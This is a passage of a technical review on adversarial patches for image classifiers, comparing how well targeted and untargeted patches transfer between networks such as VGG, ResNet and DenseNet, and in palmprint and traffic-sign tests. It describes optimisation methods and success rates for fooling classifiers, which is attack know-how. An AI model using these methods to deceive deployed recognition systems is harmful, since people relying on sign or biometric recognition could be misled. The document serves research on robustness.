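Croce and colleagues tested transfer in both directions, using ten random target classes. To train each patch, they pasted it into 200 pictures at random positions, averaged the gradients over those pictures and adjusted the patch by a small step, repeating this 1,000 times. They then tested each patch on 500 new pictures at 100 random positions each. Across the ten target classes, every rate in their table is therefore an average over 500,000 patched pictures.

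The patches from VGG succeeded on 0.0% of pictures on ResNet, and those from ResNet succeeded on 3.3% on VGG. Adding momentum to the optimisation, which earlier researchers had found to help faint noise transfer between networks, left the first rate unchanged and lowered the second to 1.3%.

These failures occurred even though 50-pixel patches can fool the test networks. Patches optimised directly on VGG succeed on 99.6% of pictures. An attacker can also find effective patches without gradients. Croce and colleagues' random search reached 70.8% on VGG and 30.4% on ResNet for the same ten classes. The search needs 100,000 rounds and tests the patch on 30 pictures in each, but on VGG it succeeded about 20 times as often as transfer.

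How well the random search works for a class can depend heavily on the network. Its "digital clock" patches succeeded on 97% of pictures on VGG and 93% on ResNet, but its "colobus" (a kind of monkey) patches succeeded on 80% on VGG and 0.0% on ResNet. A colobus patch that works on ResNet must exist, because patches made with gradients averaged 94.9% there across the ten classes, so even the worst class must have reached at least 49%.

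### How much damage comes from covering the picture?

Any patch can cause errors by hiding part of the picture, so the accuracy drops in Yang and colleagues' table may not be evidence of partial transfer. Their patches cover about as much area as a square 67 pixels on a side. Pasting plain grey squares of the same size at the same positions would separate the two effects, but they didn't report such a test.

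Their grey-rectangle attack, described earlier, shows how harmful covering part of a picture can be in the worst case. It needed to cover only 6.6% of the picture on ResNet-50 and 6.9% on DenseNet-121. The attack in *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) needed even less area. It draws thin, flat-coloured strokes, and with these set to cover a nominal 2% of the picture, it changed ResNet-50's output on 98.4% of pictures. But both attacks try up to 10,000 arrangements on each picture and keep the most damaging, so a patch placed without such a search would do far less harm.

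An adversarial pattern should do at least as much harm as a plain square of the same size, so covering part of the image probably accounts for no more than ResNet-50's total drop of 10.3 points. DenseNet-121 seems about as sensitive to covering as ResNet-50, since the grey rectangles had to cover almost the same area on both. If covering also accounts for no more than about 10 points of DenseNet-121's drop, the remaining 6 or so came from the pattern made using VGG19.

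This estimate is uncertain because each accuracy comes from 1,000 pictures, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, and because the area needed by a search is only a rough guide to sensitivity at ordinary positions. Still, it suggests that the patches transferred slightly to DenseNet-121, mostly causing misclassifications into classes other than the target. For ResNet-50, covering part of the picture could account for the whole drop in accuracy.

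All of these patches had a target class, so the accuracies don't show how well patches optimised only to cause errors would transfer.

### Why one test finds 65% and the others almost nothing

The tests differ in so many ways that no single comparison isolates the cause, but some explanations can still be ruled out or at least limited.

Patch placement is an unlikely cause. The tutorial used random positions during both optimisation and testing, as did Croce and colleagues. Yang and colleagues don't say where they placed their patches, but these succeeded against VGG19 on 98.2% of pictures, so the positions can't have seriously hindered them.

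The area of a single patch doesn't explain why the tutorial's results differ from those of Yang and colleagues, whose patches were slightly larger. Croce and colleagues' patches were smaller, which may have reduced their transfer. But extra area didn't help when Croce and colleagues optimised a frame around the edge of the picture. The frame was six pixels wide and covered 10.4% of the picture, more than any of the patches. Whichever of the two networks it was optimised on, it succeeded on over 99% of pictures on that network and 0.0% on the other.

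Repeated patches could account for much of the difference. As explained earlier, the tutorial's rates probably average results from pictures with one to four copies of the patch. The notebook runs the flawed evaluation code for DenseNet-121 instead of reading saved results, so the flaw almost certainly affects the 65% figure.

The flaw also matters much more here than on ResNet-34, where the single-patch rate for pineapple had to be at least 94.9%. On DenseNet-121 the same formula for the lowest possible single-patch rate $s_1$ gives

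$$s_1 \ge 4 \times 0.6528 - 3 = -0.39$$

which is no limit at all. A patch that never worked alone, but succeeded on 61% of pictures with two copies and on all of them with three or four, would produce the same 65%. That is an extreme case, but several copies could easily succeed where one fails. DenseNet-121 averages its final feature maps over the whole picture, so each extra copy adds evidence for "pineapple" while hiding more of the original image.

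A milder assumption is that every copy has the same chance of success and that the copies act independently, which gives a success rate with $n$ copies of

$$s_n = 1 - (1 - s_1)^n$$

If the copies of the patch acted independently, an average of 65.28% would correspond to a single-patch rate of about 38%. This is only an illustration, since the copies' effects probably add up.

The top-5 result shows that some of the transfer is real. The formula gives a minimum of 30% for the top-5 rate of 82.58%, so a single patch puts "pineapple" among DenseNet-121's top five classes on at least 30% of pictures, compared with about 0.5% with no patch. It would be surprising if the class reached the top five that often and almost never came first, so the true single-patch top-1 rate is probably well above the 1.7% that Yang and colleagues found. A corrected run would need only one extra line of code, to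 copy the pictures before pasting each patch.

**The choice of class** may have helped the tutorial. Success rates vary widely between classes even on a patch's own network, and the tutorial tested transfer with only one. But a favourable class is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the other tests included many classes and few or none of them can have transferred nearly as well:

- For Croce and colleagues' patches from VGG to ResNet, an average that rounds to 0.0% over ten classes means that no class exceeded 0.5%. One of the ten was "digital clock", which the random search found easy on both networks.
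- From ResNet to VGG, the average of 3.3% means that the best class reached at most about 33%, and only if the other nine failed completely.
- Yang and colleagues' 1.7% on DenseNet-121 leaves room for a few easy classes. If they drew a random target for each picture, as in their main experiments, at most about 2.6% of classes could have transferred at a rate of 65%.

If class were the only difference, "pineapple" would therefore have to be among the easiest 26 or so of the 1,000 classes. That is possible, particularly if the tutorial's example was chosen because it looked good, but somewhat unlikely.

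**The pair of networks** is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every result near zero involves a VGG network as either source or test network, and the 65% result doesn't. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 both have shortcuts between layers, and both average the final feature maps before the output layer. VGG networks have no such shortcuts, and they pass the final grid of features to fully connected layers with separate weights for each position. A patch optimised to dominate the average on ResNet-34 would go through the same kind of averaging on DenseNet-121, but a patch from VGG19 was never optimised against an average. This plausibly explains why patches would transfer better between residual and dense networks, though none of the three tests checks it.

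The tutorial calls the two architectures completely different and gives another reason for the transfer. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so they may rely on the same quirks of its images. Shared training data may be necessary for good transfer, but it isn't enough, because the VGG and residual networks in the other two tests were also trained on ImageNet and their patches hardly transferred.

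The optimisation method also differs. The tutorial starts from plain grey and takes steps in proportion to the gradient, whereas Croce and colleagues use only the gradient's sign, so every colour value changes by the same amount at each step. The sign method may add more fine detail that only the source network responds to. The tutorial's smoother method may rely more on broad colours and shapes, such as a pineapple's leaves, which other networks also recognise. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same pair of networks in these tests.

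Sen and Dasgupta's DenseNet-161 results, described earlier, may offer a little more evidence. If those patches came from another network, as seems possible, their average transfer rate over the five classes was 3% at 32 pixels, 10% at 48 and 36% at 64, and the patches for one class, "cock", failed at every size. Pineapple's 65% would then be high but not extraordinary, and transfer would depend strongly on both class and size. Even then, the evidence would be inconclusive, because the rates probably also include repeated patches.

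The most likely explanation is that the patches were repeated and the two networks were more similar, and the class may also have been favourable. A single targeted patch probably transfers between some residual and dense networks, but at a rate below 65%, and the pineapple result shouldn't be taken as typical of convolutional networks.

### Transfer when any error counts

Even if a patch no longer produces its target class on another network, it can still help an attacker who only wants errors. Dutta and Zhang (2025) tested this in *IAP* with patches designed to be almost invisible. For each picture, the researchers choose a position that gives the source network evidence for the true class, but where busy texture makes changes hard to notice. The patch starts as the picture's own pixels, and each update changes a pixel's three colour channels by the same amount to preserve its basic colour.

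The patches are large, covering 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the picture. They made the networks they were designed for classify more than 99% of pictures as "toaster". The 28 participants in a study detected them only 4.2% of the time.

Dutta and Zhang tested patches from two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, on three other VGG networks, two smaller residual networks and the very compact SqueezeNet. They counted untargeted success and made no changes to improve transfer. They describe the success rates as reasonable and report that the rates depended on how similar the source and test networks were in design and on their relative size.

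The effects of size and design are difficult to separate in this test. ResNet-18 has the same general design as ResNet-50 but far fewer layers. SqueezeNet differs from both source networks in design and is also much smaller, so either difference could explain a low rate on it.

These patches leave most of the picture visible, so when one causes an error on a new network, the hidden part is unlikely to be the main reason. But each patch only has to work on one picture in one position, and a picture that was already close to another class may need only a small change to be misclassified. The results therefore don't show how a universal patch would transfer.

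*BB-PATCH* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) reports much larger effects for patches meant to work anywhere in a picture. Its method estimates gradients from changes in the network's loss, so it needs no access to the weights. The paper compares this method with its own version of Brown and colleagues' patch, which uses the weights. The table shows ImageNet accuracy when each patch is tested on a network other than the one used to make it.

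| Source network | Test network | Clean accuracy | Under BB-Patch | Under Brown and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VGG16 | 64.06% | 34.22% | 31.24% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNet | 68.20% | 34.21% | 39.46% |
| VGG16 | ResNet-50 | 68.02% | 35.88% | 33.16% |
| VGG16 | MobileNet | 68.20% | 35.21% | 37.38% |
| MobileNet | ResNet-50 | 68.02% | 35.92% | 30.12% |
| MobileNet | VGG16 | 64.06% | 35.88% | 36.96% |

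The transfer results in the BB-Patch column are suspiciously close to the source networks' results. The patches reduced accuracy on their own source networks to 34.21% for ResNet-50, 35.88% for VGG16 and 35.92% for MobileNet. Three of the six transfer results repeat the source network's figure to the hundredth of a percentage point, and two more are within 0.04 points of it. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the patch works independently of the architecture, but a mistake in copying or labelling the results seems more likely. The networks' clean accuracies differ by up to 4 points, and even a patch that transferred perfectly would be unlikely to leave two different networks with exactly the same accuracy.

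The last column doesn't show this pattern and looks more believable. Accuracy there falls by 27 to 38 points, compared with 10 to 16 in Yang and colleagues' test, although both groups started from the same published method. For example, patches from a VGG network lower the accuracy of a version of MobileNet by 31 points in the last column and by 13 in Yang and colleagues' test.

Patch size could explain the difference, but Kumar and colleagues don't report it. A patch covering a quarter of the picture would cause many errors even without an adversarial pattern. They also don't say whether the comparison patches had a target class. Their results show that a patch trained on one network can cause many errors on another, but not how many of those errors result from that training.

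### Similar networks, unequal directions

Two newer experiments outside ImageNet also suggest that transfer depends on both the method and the networks. Liu and colleagues attacked palmprint recognition, making patches on each of seven networks and testing them on the others. Of the four methods they compared, the plain gradient-based one transferred worst and most unevenly. They suggest that this method depends more heavily on the source network's gradients. Croce and colleagues' patches, made with a similar procedure, also transferred poorly.

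*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches placed along the edges of traffic signs, using ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNet and a traffic-sign network called Gtsrb-CNN. Patches were made on each network and tested on the others, without any technique to improve transfer. Success rates on the other networks were as high as 74%, but patches from the two ResNets and MobileNet did poorly on Gtsrb-CNN. The paper suggests this was because its architecture is different.

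The 74% probably overstates how often an attack would transfer, because it leaves out attacks that failed on the source network. For each kind of sign, the researchers selected ten pictures that had already fooled the source network and tried only those on the other networks.

Patches made on other networks worked poorly on Gtsrb-CNN, but patches made on Gtsrb-CNN worked well on the other three networks. The difference between two architectures is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain this result. Gtsrb-CNN may be harder to fool with any patch made on another network, or optimising a patch on it may produce patterns that other networks also respond to. Croce and colleagues' results were also slightly uneven, at 3.3% from ResNet to VGG and 0.0% from VGG to ResNet.

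### What is known about residual and dense networks

None of the studies discussed here tests how well both targeted and untargeted patches transfer in both directions between a full set of residual and dense networks. The tutorial covers one targeted patch, made on a residual network and tested on a dense one. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of network, but only with patches made on VGG19.

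Dutta and Zhang come closest for untargeted attacks, with a 95% success rate on DenseNet-121 for patches that started on ResNet-50. But after 400 steps on ResNet-50, the attack refined each patch for 200 more steps by querying DenseNet-121 up to 12,000 times per picture. The 95% was measured after both stages, and they don't report the success rate before the queries began.

These studies report no results for patches optimised on a dense network and tested on a residual one. The tutorial's 65% can't be used as an estimate for that direction, because transfer was uneven between VGG and ResNet and among the traffic-sign networks.

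## What happens when a patch is trained on several networks at once?

A patch optimised on several networks at once causes many errors on other convolutional networks but rarely makes them predict its target class. Patches optimised on three networks and covering 5% of the picture lowered the accuracy of seven other ordinarily trained networks by about 20 to 36 percentage points, but made the target class their top prediction on only 2% to 12% of pictures.

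### The joint objective

Pintor and colleagues, following Brown and colleagues, add up the targeted losses on $M$ source networks:

$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,l}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \ell_m\big(A(p, x_j, l, t),\; \hat{y}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the cross-entropy loss on network $m$, and $x_1, \dots, x_J$ are the training pictures. Pintor and colleagues run every patched picture through each source network and average all the resulting gradients before updating the patch. Otherwise the update is the same as for a single network.

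Training one patch on three networks, with 20 pictures and 5,000 updates, takes 300,000 gradient computations, about 13 times as many as *Tutorial 10* used for a patch on a single network.

Averaging over networks should favour patterns that work on all of them, for the same reason that averaging over pictures makes a patch universal. Suppose network $m$'s gradient is the sum of a part $s$ that all the networks have in common and a part $d_m$ that is peculiar to it. The average gradient is then

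$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (s + d_m) = s + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m$$

Averaging the gradients leaves the shared part at its full length. If the parts specific to each network are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is only $1/\sqrt{M}$ as long as any one of them, where $M$ is the number of networks. This is 58% with three networks and 41% with six. Real gradients won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the updates should still lean towards changes that help on every network.

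Because the loss adds log-probabilities, a source network that is hard to fool can reduce the patch's success on the others. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the optimisation maximises the product of the target class's probabilities across the networks. Suppose one patch gives the target class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 on three networks, and a second patch gives it 0.1 on all three. The products are 0.00081 and 0.001, so the second patch scores better. But the first patch fools two networks, while the second may fool none, since some other class can easily have a probability above 0.1.

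The training objective does not require a patch to use the same pattern against every network. A large enough patch could contain one pattern that fools a residual network and an unrelated one that fools a VGG network. High success on all the source networks is therefore weak evidence of transfer, and an attacker still has to test the patch on a network left out of the optimisation.

### Four networks against a fifth

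Brown and colleagues tested this in 2017 on Inception-v3, ResNet-50, VGG16, VGG19 and Xception, a later relative of Inception. They trained one patch on all five networks and averaged its success over the same five. They trained another on four networks and tested it on the fifth. For comparison, they also tested the toaster photograph described earlier and a patch trained on a single network.

The target success rate was plotted against the share of the picture that the patch covered, using 400 pictures and random positions for each patch size. The targeted attack transferred to the held-out network, but the patch had to be larger there to reach the same success rate as on the networks used in the optimisation.

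With 400 pictures, the standard error of a single point can be as large as 2.5 percentage points, so the plot doesn't support much finer comparisons. The control was a toaster, so the results probably cover only that target class.

It also isn't clear which of the five networks was held out, or whether each was held out in turn. If it was VGG16, the patch was still trained on VGG19, which differs only in depth, so success would be weak evidence of transfer to a different design.

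Brown and colleagues also printed a patch and tried it on Demitasse, an object-recognition phone app whose network they had not used. The patch had some effect, but only when it took up a significant part of the picture. They hadn't adjusted its colours for a printer, which may partly explain why the effect was weak.

### Ten patches from three small networks

The ImageNet-Patch collection provides numerical results for many more networks. Pintor and colleagues made it so that other researchers could test a network without optimising their own patches. Each of its ten patches has a different target class: soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular phone.

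The source networks were ResNet-18, the compact SqueezeNet, and AlexNet, a comparatively shallow network from 2012. Each patch is 50 pixels wide, randomly rotated by up to 22.5 degrees either way and randomly shifted by up to 68 pixels from the centre. An unrotated patch therefore stays at least 19 pixels from the edge of the picture. Pintor and colleagues pasted each of the ten patches into 5,000 test pictures and ran the resulting 50,000 pictures through 127 networks, including the three source networks.

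The table gives averages over the ten patches for nine of these networks. The last three are versions of ResNet-50 that different research groups trained on pictures with faint adversarial noise to make the networks resist it.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under patch | Target success, top-1 | Target success, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (source) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
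| ResNet-18 (source) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| SqueezeNet (source) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Salman) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
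| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Wong) | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% | 3.9% |

### Where GoogLeNet's errors go

When the targeted patches transferred to GoogLeNet, the errors they caused were mostly not the target class. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 46.9%, so at least 22.8% of all pictures went from right to wrong. The target class came first on only 9.0% of pictures. Even if GoogLeNet had classified all of those correctly before, at least 13.8% of all pictures must have changed from the true class to some third class.

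The target class accounts for 67% of SqueezeNet's errors under the patch, 17% of GoogLeNet's, and less than 4% of MobileNet's.

On new networks, the patches kept more of their effect on accuracy than of their target success. On the three source networks, they lowered accuracy by 45 points on average and reached an average target success of 43%. On GoogLeNet, MobileNet and Inception-v3, the drop in accuracy was 44% to 63% of the source average, but target success was only 4% to 25% of its source average. Some of the lost accuracy comes from covering part of the picture, as any patch would, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well the errors transfer.

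The target class is still among GoogLeNet's ten highest outputs on 48.2% of pictures, whereas an arbitrary class would be there about 1% of the time. On 39% of pictures, the target ranks from second to tenth. The patch therefore provides evidence for its class on GoogLeNet, but usually not enough to beat every other class.

These averages could hide large differences between the ten patches. An average of 9.0% would fit ten patches that each succeed on 9% of pictures, or one that succeeds on 90% and nine that always fail. Pintor and colleagues made only targeted patches, so their results don't measure how many errors a jointly optimised untargeted patch would cause.

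### Modest success on the source networks

Even the networks used to optimise the patches assigned the target class to only 26% to 61% of pictures. Croce and colleagues optimised patches of the same size on a single residual network, and these succeeded on 95%.

Some loss is to be expected from joint optimisation. If $L_m(p)$ is the average loss of patch $p$ on network $m$, then

$$\min_{p} \sum_{m} L_m(p) \;\ge\; \sum_{m} \min_{p} L_m(p)$$

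because one patch can't have a lower total loss than a separate best patch for each network. The size of the loss is harder to predict. AlexNet had the lowest target success of the three, and it may have held back the other two in the way the example with probabilities describes.

Two other choices may have contributed. Pintor and colleagues used 20 training pictures, while Croce and colleagues used 200, and a patch optimised thousands of times on the same 20 backgrounds may fit them too closely. Pintor and colleagues also rotated their patches, which makes the task harder. They don't report patches optimised on only one of the three networks, so we can't tell how much each choice weakened the patches.

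The transfer results should be read in light of the patches' modest success on the source networks. A patch that makes ResNet-18 predict the target class for fewer than half of the pictures was unlikely to make GoogLeNet do so for most of them. Better optimised patches might also transfer better, or they might only fit the source networks more closely.

### Random patches as a control

Pintor and colleagues also tested randomly generated patches, to see how much their optimisation added. Across networks, the correlation between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on patched images was 0.99 with random patches and 0.85 with optimised ones. Clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 98% of the variation in patched accuracy between networks when the patches are random, but only 72% when they are optimised.

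The optimised patterns therefore hurt some networks more than others, and differences in how good the networks are in general don't explain this. A high correlation doesn't show that random patches are harmless, because it would be just as high if they took ten points off every network's accuracy.

As estimated earlier from Yang and colleagues' results, ResNet-50 probably loses no more than about 10 points when 9% of the picture is covered. GoogLeNet lost 23 points to patches just over half that size. Unless GoogLeNet is much more sensitive to having part of the picture covered, more than half of its loss probably came from the patches' patterns.

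### Adversarially trained and other networks

The three adversarially trained networks lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy, but the patches made them predict the target class at most 0.5% of the time. Pintor and colleagues conclude that patches can still cause errors in these networks but can't control which class they predict. They also found that such networks kept more of their accuracy than expected from the general trend.

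It is less certain that the optimised pattern contributed to these networks' errors. The target class reached the top ten on only 3% to 5% of pictures, so the patches provided very little evidence for it. Most of the lost accuracy could come simply from the patch covering part of the picture. The random-patch results for these three networks would show whether it does, but the published correlations combine those results with the results for all the other networks.

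Training on far more images than ImageNet contains didn't reliably protect networks from patches. In the detailed results, two networks trained this way lost only 6 and 9 points of accuracy, but a third lost 23 and had a target success rate of 10.4%, almost the same as GoogLeNet's result.

Among networks outside the ensemble, accuracy fell most, by 37 points, on one designed to be less sensitive to small shifts of the picture. Its clean accuracy of 56.6% is very close to AlexNet's, so it may well be a modified AlexNet, and its resemblance to a source network would then explain the large drop. Even so, target success was only 9.3%, compared with 25.6% on AlexNet itself.

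Across all 127 networks, those with lower accuracy under patch tended to have higher target success, but the correlation was only −0.44, and for the top ten classes it was only −0.11. A network that makes many errors under these patches therefore does not necessarily predict their target classes often.

### The same patches on other networks

Researchers were still using the ten patches in 2025 and 2026. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested them on ten networks with a different set of 5,000 pictures. The reported attack success rate appears to be target success, because the values on the three source networks are close to those in the original test. The table shows the results for convolutional networks outside the ensemble. The last column is for pictures that also had Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel.

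| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under patch | Target success | Target success with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% | 39.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.5% | 47.4% | 10.9% | 31.7% |
| Xception | 74.9% | 38.9% | 8.3% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% | 27.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.1% | 51.6% | 4.5% | 30.7% |

Kumar and Agarwal write that the patches transfer well, but this is true only if any error counts as a success. On these five networks, between 9% and 22% of the errors were predictions of the target class. One of their two main examples of good transfer is ResNet-18, which was one of the networks used to train the patches.

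The results with noise are more surprising, because random noise contains no particular evidence for "banana" or "sock". Target success rises from 4.5% to 30.7% on MobileNet-V2 and at least triples on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The noise probably weakens the evidence for the true class, so a target class already near the top can come first. This would fit GoogLeNet's high top-10 rate in the original test.

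Accuracy also falls much further with noise, to 20% on ResNet-50 and 7% on MobileNet-V2. But Kumar and Agarwal don't report accuracy with noise but no patch, so the extra errors may come from the noise alone.

Their results can be compared with those for patches from a single source, because Yang and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. The patches from VGG19 covered 9% of the picture, lowered the two networks' accuracy by 10 and 13 points, and almost never produced the target class. The jointly optimised patches covered only 5% but lowered the accuracy of the same two designs by 22 and 26 points, and produced the target class on 7.0% and 4.5% of pictures.

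This is the best evidence here that joint optimisation improves transfer, but it doesn't isolate that effect. ResNet-18 is closely related to ResNet-50, so having one similar source network may matter more than having three. The target classes, test pictures and optimisation settings also differ. Retraining the ten patches on ResNet-18 alone would help separate these explanations.

### Smaller patches and chosen positions

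Kimhi and colleagues used three of the ten patches ("plate", "electric guitar" and "typewriter keyboard") without rotation. They counted errors of any kind on pictures that the network had classified correctly before. At full size and in random positions, the patches caused errors on 32% to 39% of these pictures for ResNet-50 and 47% to 48% for MobileNet-V2. They tested EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network from 2019, only with "plate", which caused errors on 38%.

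On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the rates were 36% for "plate", 24% for "electric guitar" and 21% for "typewriter keyboard". Adversarial training therefore helped much less against one patch than against the other two.

When Kimhi and colleagues shrank the patches to 25 pixels, a quarter of the original area, the patches no longer worked better on the networks used to train them. ResNet-18, one of those networks, had the highest error rate with the full-sized "plate" patch, at 57%. With the small version it erred on 22% of pictures, compared with 35% for MobileNet-V2, which was not used in training. The patches were optimised at a fixed size, so the patterns that worked on ResNet-18 may not survive shrinking.

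The errors also depend on what the patch hides. Without access to the attacked classifier, Kimhi and colleagues used another network to separate objects from background, then placed the patch where that network assigned the highest confidence to an object. With the full-sized "plate" patch, this placement raised the error rate by 3 to 7 percentage points over random positions, for instance from 39% to 46% on ResNet-50. Part of the harm thus seems to come from covering the object, as expected if the patches work on new networks largely by causing untargeted errors.

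### Six palmprint networks against a seventh

The most successful transfer of jointly optimised patches comes from Liu and colleagues' palmprint tests, where patches optimised on six other networks succeeded on 89.5% of pictures for VGG-16. Liu and colleagues don't state the attacker's goal for these tests, but they almost certainly counted any error as a success. Their best targeted patch optimised on VGG-16 itself never exceeded 10.4%, and targeted patches would be very unlikely to do so much better on a network they had never been optimised on.

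In Liu and colleagues' single-source tests, their cross-shaped patch succeeded most often and most consistently across the pairs of networks. The square patch also worked well on several networks but did noticeably worse on some specialised palmprint networks, particularly CCNet.

They then optimised patches on six networks at a time and tested them on the one left out. The table compares their two patches with a plain gradient-based method and CSPA, an earlier cross-shaped attack.

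| Held-out network | Plain gradient | CSPA | Liu and colleagues, square | Liu and colleagues, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 22.2% | 43.8% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 30.2% | 83.7% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 73.5% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| VGG-16 | 87.1% | 96.3% | 99.2% | 89.5% |
| CompNet | 12.2% | 97.0% | 61.0% | 98.7% |
| CCNet | 0.2% | 41.5% | 8.0% | 79.3% |
| CO3Net | 13.6% | 96.6% | 72.5% | 96.7% |

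All four methods used the same six source networks in each row, but their average success ranged from 34% for the plain gradient method to 91% for the cross. Adding source networks is therefore not enough by itself to make a patch transfer well. On CCNet, the plain gradient patch had almost no effect even after being optimised jointly on six networks, two of which were, like CCNet, specialised for palmprints.

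Much of the advantage of Liu and colleagues' method may come from the helper network that adjusts the patch to each picture. In a separate test with access to the attacked network, removing the helper and two other additions cut success on CompNet from 99.8% to 35.8%. Restoring only the helper raised it to 89.5%. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on held-out networks, so it isn't certain that the helper matters as much for transfer.

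The six-to-one test is better described as more favorable to the attacker than the single-source test, although Liu and colleagues call it stricter. An attacker with six source networks has more information than an attacker with one, and the attacked network is new to the patch in both tests.

Liu and colleagues also optimised patches on the Tongji dataset and tested them unchanged on networks trained on IITD, which contains different people's palms. On five of the seven networks, the cross-shaped patches had success rates within 13 percentage points of those for patches optimised directly on IITD, including slightly higher rates on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. The success rate fell from 93% to 70% on CompNet and from 79% to 28% on CCNet.

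## Why does a chosen class transfer less well than an error, and what narrows the gap?

A patch usually loses part of its effect when moved to another network. The remaining effect is often enough to cause an error but too weak to produce the target class. How much remains seems to depend on whether the patch relies on features that both networks use. Most of the evidence for this comes from whole-picture noise, which changes every pixel slightly, and some of it may not apply to patches.

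### The same attacks with both goals

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compare many methods for making noise that covers the whole picture, and run several of them both to cause any error and to force a chosen class. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they used ResNet-50's weights to compute noise that changed no colour value by more than 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. They then tested the noisy pictures on other networks, which they had not queried when making the noise.

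The five methods below alter the picture while computing the gradient, so that the noise has to work on many versions of the picture. Each cell gives the error rate of the untargeted attack, then the target success rate of the targeted attack, in percent.

| How the method alters the picture | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-V2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its style (STM) | 97.5 / 99.9 | 90.2 / 14.9 | 88.9 / 16.4 | 88.3 / 19.6 |
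| Shuffles and rotates blocks (BSR) | 99.0 / 100.0 | 96.8 / 27.2 | 95.6 / 25.9 | 90.8 / 15.1 |
| Bends it (DeCoWA) | 92.6 / 100.0 | 98.7 / 20.7 | 97.7 / 21.7 | 94.2 / 15.3 |
| Applies random operators and noise (OPS) | 99.8 / 84.4 | 98.8 / 19.7 | 98.6 / 26.0 | 98.7 / 27.3 |
| Learns which changes to combine (L2T) | 99.5 / 100.0 | 95.1 / 80.5 | 94.2 / 88.6 | 90.7 / 79.4 |

With the first four methods, the untargeted noise caused errors on 88% to 99% of pictures on the test networks, but the targeted noise produced the chosen class on only 15% to 27%. The targeted attacks had 300 updates per picture and the untargeted ones had 10, so a lack of computing time can't explain the gap. With L2T, the gap was only 6 to 15 percentage points.

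Wang and colleagues didn't include a dense network. Their noise is also image-specific, which is an easier task than making a universal patch.

### An error needs less agreement between networks

The simplest explanation is that an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes and a targeted attack with only one. An error transfers whenever the test network stops ranking the true class first, but the target class transfers only if both networks respond to the patch in much the same way.

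With Pintor and colleagues' jointly optimised patches, the target class accounted for 17% of GoogLeNet's errors, compared with the 0.1% expected if errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes. The patches clearly provide evidence for their class on GoogLeNet, but usually not enough to make the network predict it.

A simple model shows why a weakened patch would do this. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change that a patch causes in the score of class $k$ on the source network, and suppose that the test network shows the same changes at a fraction $\rho$ of their strength:

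$$z_k(\rho) = z_k + \rho\,\Delta_k$$

In the earlier example, the husky scores 8 for "husky", 6 for "Eskimo dog" and 1 for "toaster" on both networks. If a toaster patch raises "toaster" by 8, lowers "husky" by 5 and leaves "Eskimo dog" unchanged on the source network, "toaster" wins there with 9, ahead of "Eskimo dog" with 6.

On the test network, "husky" drops below "Eskimo dog" once $\rho$ exceeds 0.4, but "toaster" doesn't come first until $\rho$ exceeds 0.625. At $\rho = 0.5$ the scores are 6 for "Eskimo dog", 5.5 for "husky" and 5 for "toaster", so the network makes an error but the target class is a close third. In GoogLeNet's results, too, the target class is often near the top but seldom first.

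Real effects won't shrink evenly across classes, so the model is only a rough guide. It also doesn't explain what determines $\rho$. The number of wrong classes can explain why there is a gap, but not how wide it is. That number was the same for every method in Wang and colleagues' test, yet L2T produced the chosen class on VGG-16 about four times as often as DeCoWA did.

### Patterns that only work on the source network

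Optimisation uses any pattern that raises the chosen class's score on the source network, even if other networks don't respond to it. In an extreme case, tested by Wang and colleagues, SU, a method designed for targeted attacks, produced the chosen class on 100% of pictures on ResNet-50 but on 6.2% on VGG-16.

If such patterns are the problem, making them harder to use should improve transfer. Naseer, Khan and colleagues tested this on whole-picture noise in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021). They trained a generator, a network that takes in a picture and produces noise for it, against ResNet-50. When they added random rotations, crops and colour changes to the training, average target success on VGG16 across ten classes rose from 63.5% to 78.8%. The gain varied by class, with "hippopotamus" rising from 43.9% to 94.9% while "grey owl" stayed at about 57%. "Grey owl"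 improved, to 85.1%, only when they used four residual networks as sources.

The training objective also affects transfer. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the target's score approaches zero as the source network becomes confident in the target class. Further optimisation then reduces the loss very little, even if the patch is still too weak to fool other networks. Maximising the target's raw score $z_{\hat{y}}$ instead keeps the gradient on that score at 1, however confident the source network becomes.

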